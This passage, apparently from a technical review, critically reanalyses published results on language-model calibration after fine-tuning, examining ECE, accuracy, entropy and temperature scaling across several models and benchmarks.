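| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6 / 37.2 / 35.9 | 0.051 / 0.317 / 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4 / 37.2 / 39.1 | 0.041 / 0.053 / 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1 / 43.9 / 44.0 | 0.023 / 0.071 / 0.073 |

Llama's accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while its ECE roughly tripled. Because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, the base model's mean confidence was at most 45.4%. If the version trained on OpenHermes was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 51.0%, a rise of at least 5 points. The accuracy gain can't explain the higher ECE, since more right answers would have lowered an overconfident model's ECE. With this many questions, noise can't explain it either. In Yoruba, which doesn't appear in the training data, confidence also rose while accuracy stayed the same.

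Huang and colleagues also repeated the training with label smoothing, which mixes each correct label with an even spread over all the labels and so discourages certainty. With smoothing, the version of Llama trained on OpenHermes had an accuracy of 43.8% and an ECE of 0.032, compared with 43.9% and 0.071 without it. The two checkpoints are almost equally accurate and come from the same base model and data, so the difference in ECE must come from how they assign confidence. This difference doesn't show which version's confidence better separates right from wrong answers, because smoothing may only have changed the scale of the confidence scores.

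Results are less clear on a second test, MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. Accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points, so the paper's summary that gains were "marginal or non-existent" doesn't hold for this test. Mistral's ECE even fell, from 0.150 to 0.132 with OpenHermes and 0.129 with Tulu 3, while its accuracy rose by 4 and 7 points. The extra right answers could account for the whole drop in ECE.

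The ECE values for MMLU-ProX are also hard to interpret. Llama's base model had an average entropy of 0.391 over the options. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and a value this low means the top option had an average probability of at least 68%. But the model was right only 19.2% of the time, so its top-answer ECE should have been at least 0.48. The reported value is 0.143, which probably comes from a different scoring method, such as one that counts all the options. The GlobalMMLU results don't have this problem.

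### Lower calibration error after further tuning

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. They reasoned that preference collapse carries over to these questions, so the models put most of their probability on one letter whether or not it is right. Tuning on questions with known answers should correct this. They trained on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a medical test, and measured the effect on 2,000 others from the same sources. ECE was between 0.142 and 0.201 before this fine-tuning and between 0.024 and 0.065 afterwards.

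The next table adds accuracy. In each cell, the first value is for the original model. The second is for a model trained only to predict the answer letter, which is the paper's main method. The third is for a model also trained to predict the question text, with no calibration term in its loss.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 62.3 / 64.1 / 89.6 | 0.195 / 0.024 / 0.088 |
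| Vicuna 7B | 43.4 / 44.8 / 83.2 | 0.142 / 0.038 / 0.122 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.1 / 66.1 / 88.5 | 0.156 / 0.054 / 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3 / 65.1 / 90.9 | 0.201 / 0.065 / 0.098 |

With the main method, accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points, while ECE fell by 10 to 17. If the models were overconfident in every bin, higher accuracy accounts for about 40% of the fall in ECE for OLMo and 11% to 13% for the others, and lower confidence accounts for the rest. Noise is not a concern for the size of the fall, but it limits conclusions about the final values. With 2,000 questions spread evenly over the bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02, so Llama's 0.024 is close to the best result this test can show.

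The models that also learned the question text have a lower ECE than the originals too, but for a different reason. On the same assumption, Llama's mean confidence rose from 82% to 98%, and its ECE fell only because its accuracy rose even more. Judged by ECE alone, both kinds of tuning seem to have made the model less overconfident, although this one raised its confidence by 17 points and the other lowered it by about 15.

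The main method's results on ARC-Challenge, which the models didn't train on, are mixed in the same way. Vicuna's accuracy rose 9.4 points, from 52.3% to 61.7%, and its ECE fell 5.2 points, from 0.085 to 0.033, so better answers could explain the whole drop in ECE. OLMo's accuracy rose 4.5 points and its ECE fell 11 points, so its confidence must have changed as well.

Part of the original error came from the scale of the models' confidence, since a fitted temperature removed 42% to 60% of the ECE on the main test. Tuning removed more in all four models. Xiao and colleagues say that tuning mostly reduced confidence in wrong answers and slightly increased it in right ones. If so, the tuned models should also separate right answers from wrong ones better, which temperature scaling can't do. But they report no AUROC, so the size of that gain is unclear.

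The paper also offers a theory of how accuracy limits calibration. Let a* be the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated version of the model can reach. For any other accuracy a, there is a model whose class-wise ECE, which averages the error over the option letters, is at most

2 × |a* − a|.

When accuracy is below a*, a model can reach an ECE of 0 without losing accuracy. Xiao and colleagues call this the calibratable regime. Above a*, ECE must be greater than 0, and they conclude that further gains in accuracy worsen calibration.

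The upper bound guarantees only that some model with that accuracy stays within it. A badly trained model with the same accuracy can have a much larger error. The threshold is doubtful for top-answer ECE, because a model can keep all its answers and give each one a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, which brings ECE to 0 at any accuracy above chance. If the model is flexible enough to do this, as the proofs assume, then a* is the highest accuracy it can reach, so any trade-off must come from the training method rather than from accuracy itself.

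For models they place above the threshold, Xiao and colleagues add a calibration term to the loss of the version that learns the question text. At the weight they recommend, this lowered accuracy in all four models, by 3 to 23 points. ECE improved from 0.122 to 0.047 for Vicuna but changed by less than 0.002 in the other three. With a smaller weight, ECE was worse in every model than without the term.

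The large accuracy gains also need checking. Even with the calibration term, accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points on the main test but only 2 to 8 on ARC-Challenge. The models may have learned something specific to the three sources, or the training set may have contained close copies of test questions. If it did, the lower ECE would be weak evidence of better calibration on new questions.

### A claim of "genuine" improvement without a calibration error

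Haj Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on reading questions in Arabic dialects and found that related languages such as Hebrew benefited no more than unrelated ones. Models that had done badly improved in every language, apparently because they had learned the answer format. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B across six languages rose from 45.3% to 78.8%.

The paper describes this model's gains as "genuine calibration improvement" on the basis of three averages, none of which compares confidence with accuracy. After tuning, the entropy over the four options fell by 0.34 bits, the top option's lead over the second rose by 0.28, and the probability of the correct option rose by 0.29.

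The probability of the correct option rises whenever a model gets more answers right. Suppose a model always gives its top option 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, so that each other option gets 0.033. If its accuracy is a, the average probability of the correct option is

0.9a + 0.033(1 − a) = 0.033 + 0.867a.

When accuracy rises by 33.5 points, this average rises by 0.29, exactly the reported increase. Yet the model's confidence hasn't changed at all.

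GPT-OSS-120B's confidence probably rose after tuning, since its top option gained a larger lead. The published entropies imply an average of about 1.20 bits before tuning and 0.86 after. With four options, that puts mean confidence between 43% and 75% before and between 55% and 85% after. Given the accuracies, the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) was between −2 and +30 points before tuning and between −24 and +6 after. These ranges are too wide to show whether calibration improved, since the model could have gone from overconfident to nearly calibrated, or from nearly calibrated to clearly underconfident.

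The opposite claim about Qwen3-4B has the same weakness. Its accuracy barely changed (72.8% before fine-tuning, 74.2% after), while its entropy rose by 0.42 bits. Haj Ahmed and colleagues call the model "already-calibrated" and treat the rise as interference from training. But if the model was overconfident before, spreading its probability more widely would have improved its calibration.

The researchers could settle both cases by computing mean confidence and ECE from the option probabilities they already have, but the small test would limit precision. Each language has only 100 questions, and at that size even a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE of about 0.07. Combining the languages would help less than it seems, because the six sets are translations of the same questions. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. In Amharic, GPT-OSS-120B fixed 34 errors and made 12 new ones,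 a gain of 22 points with a paired interval from 9 to 35.
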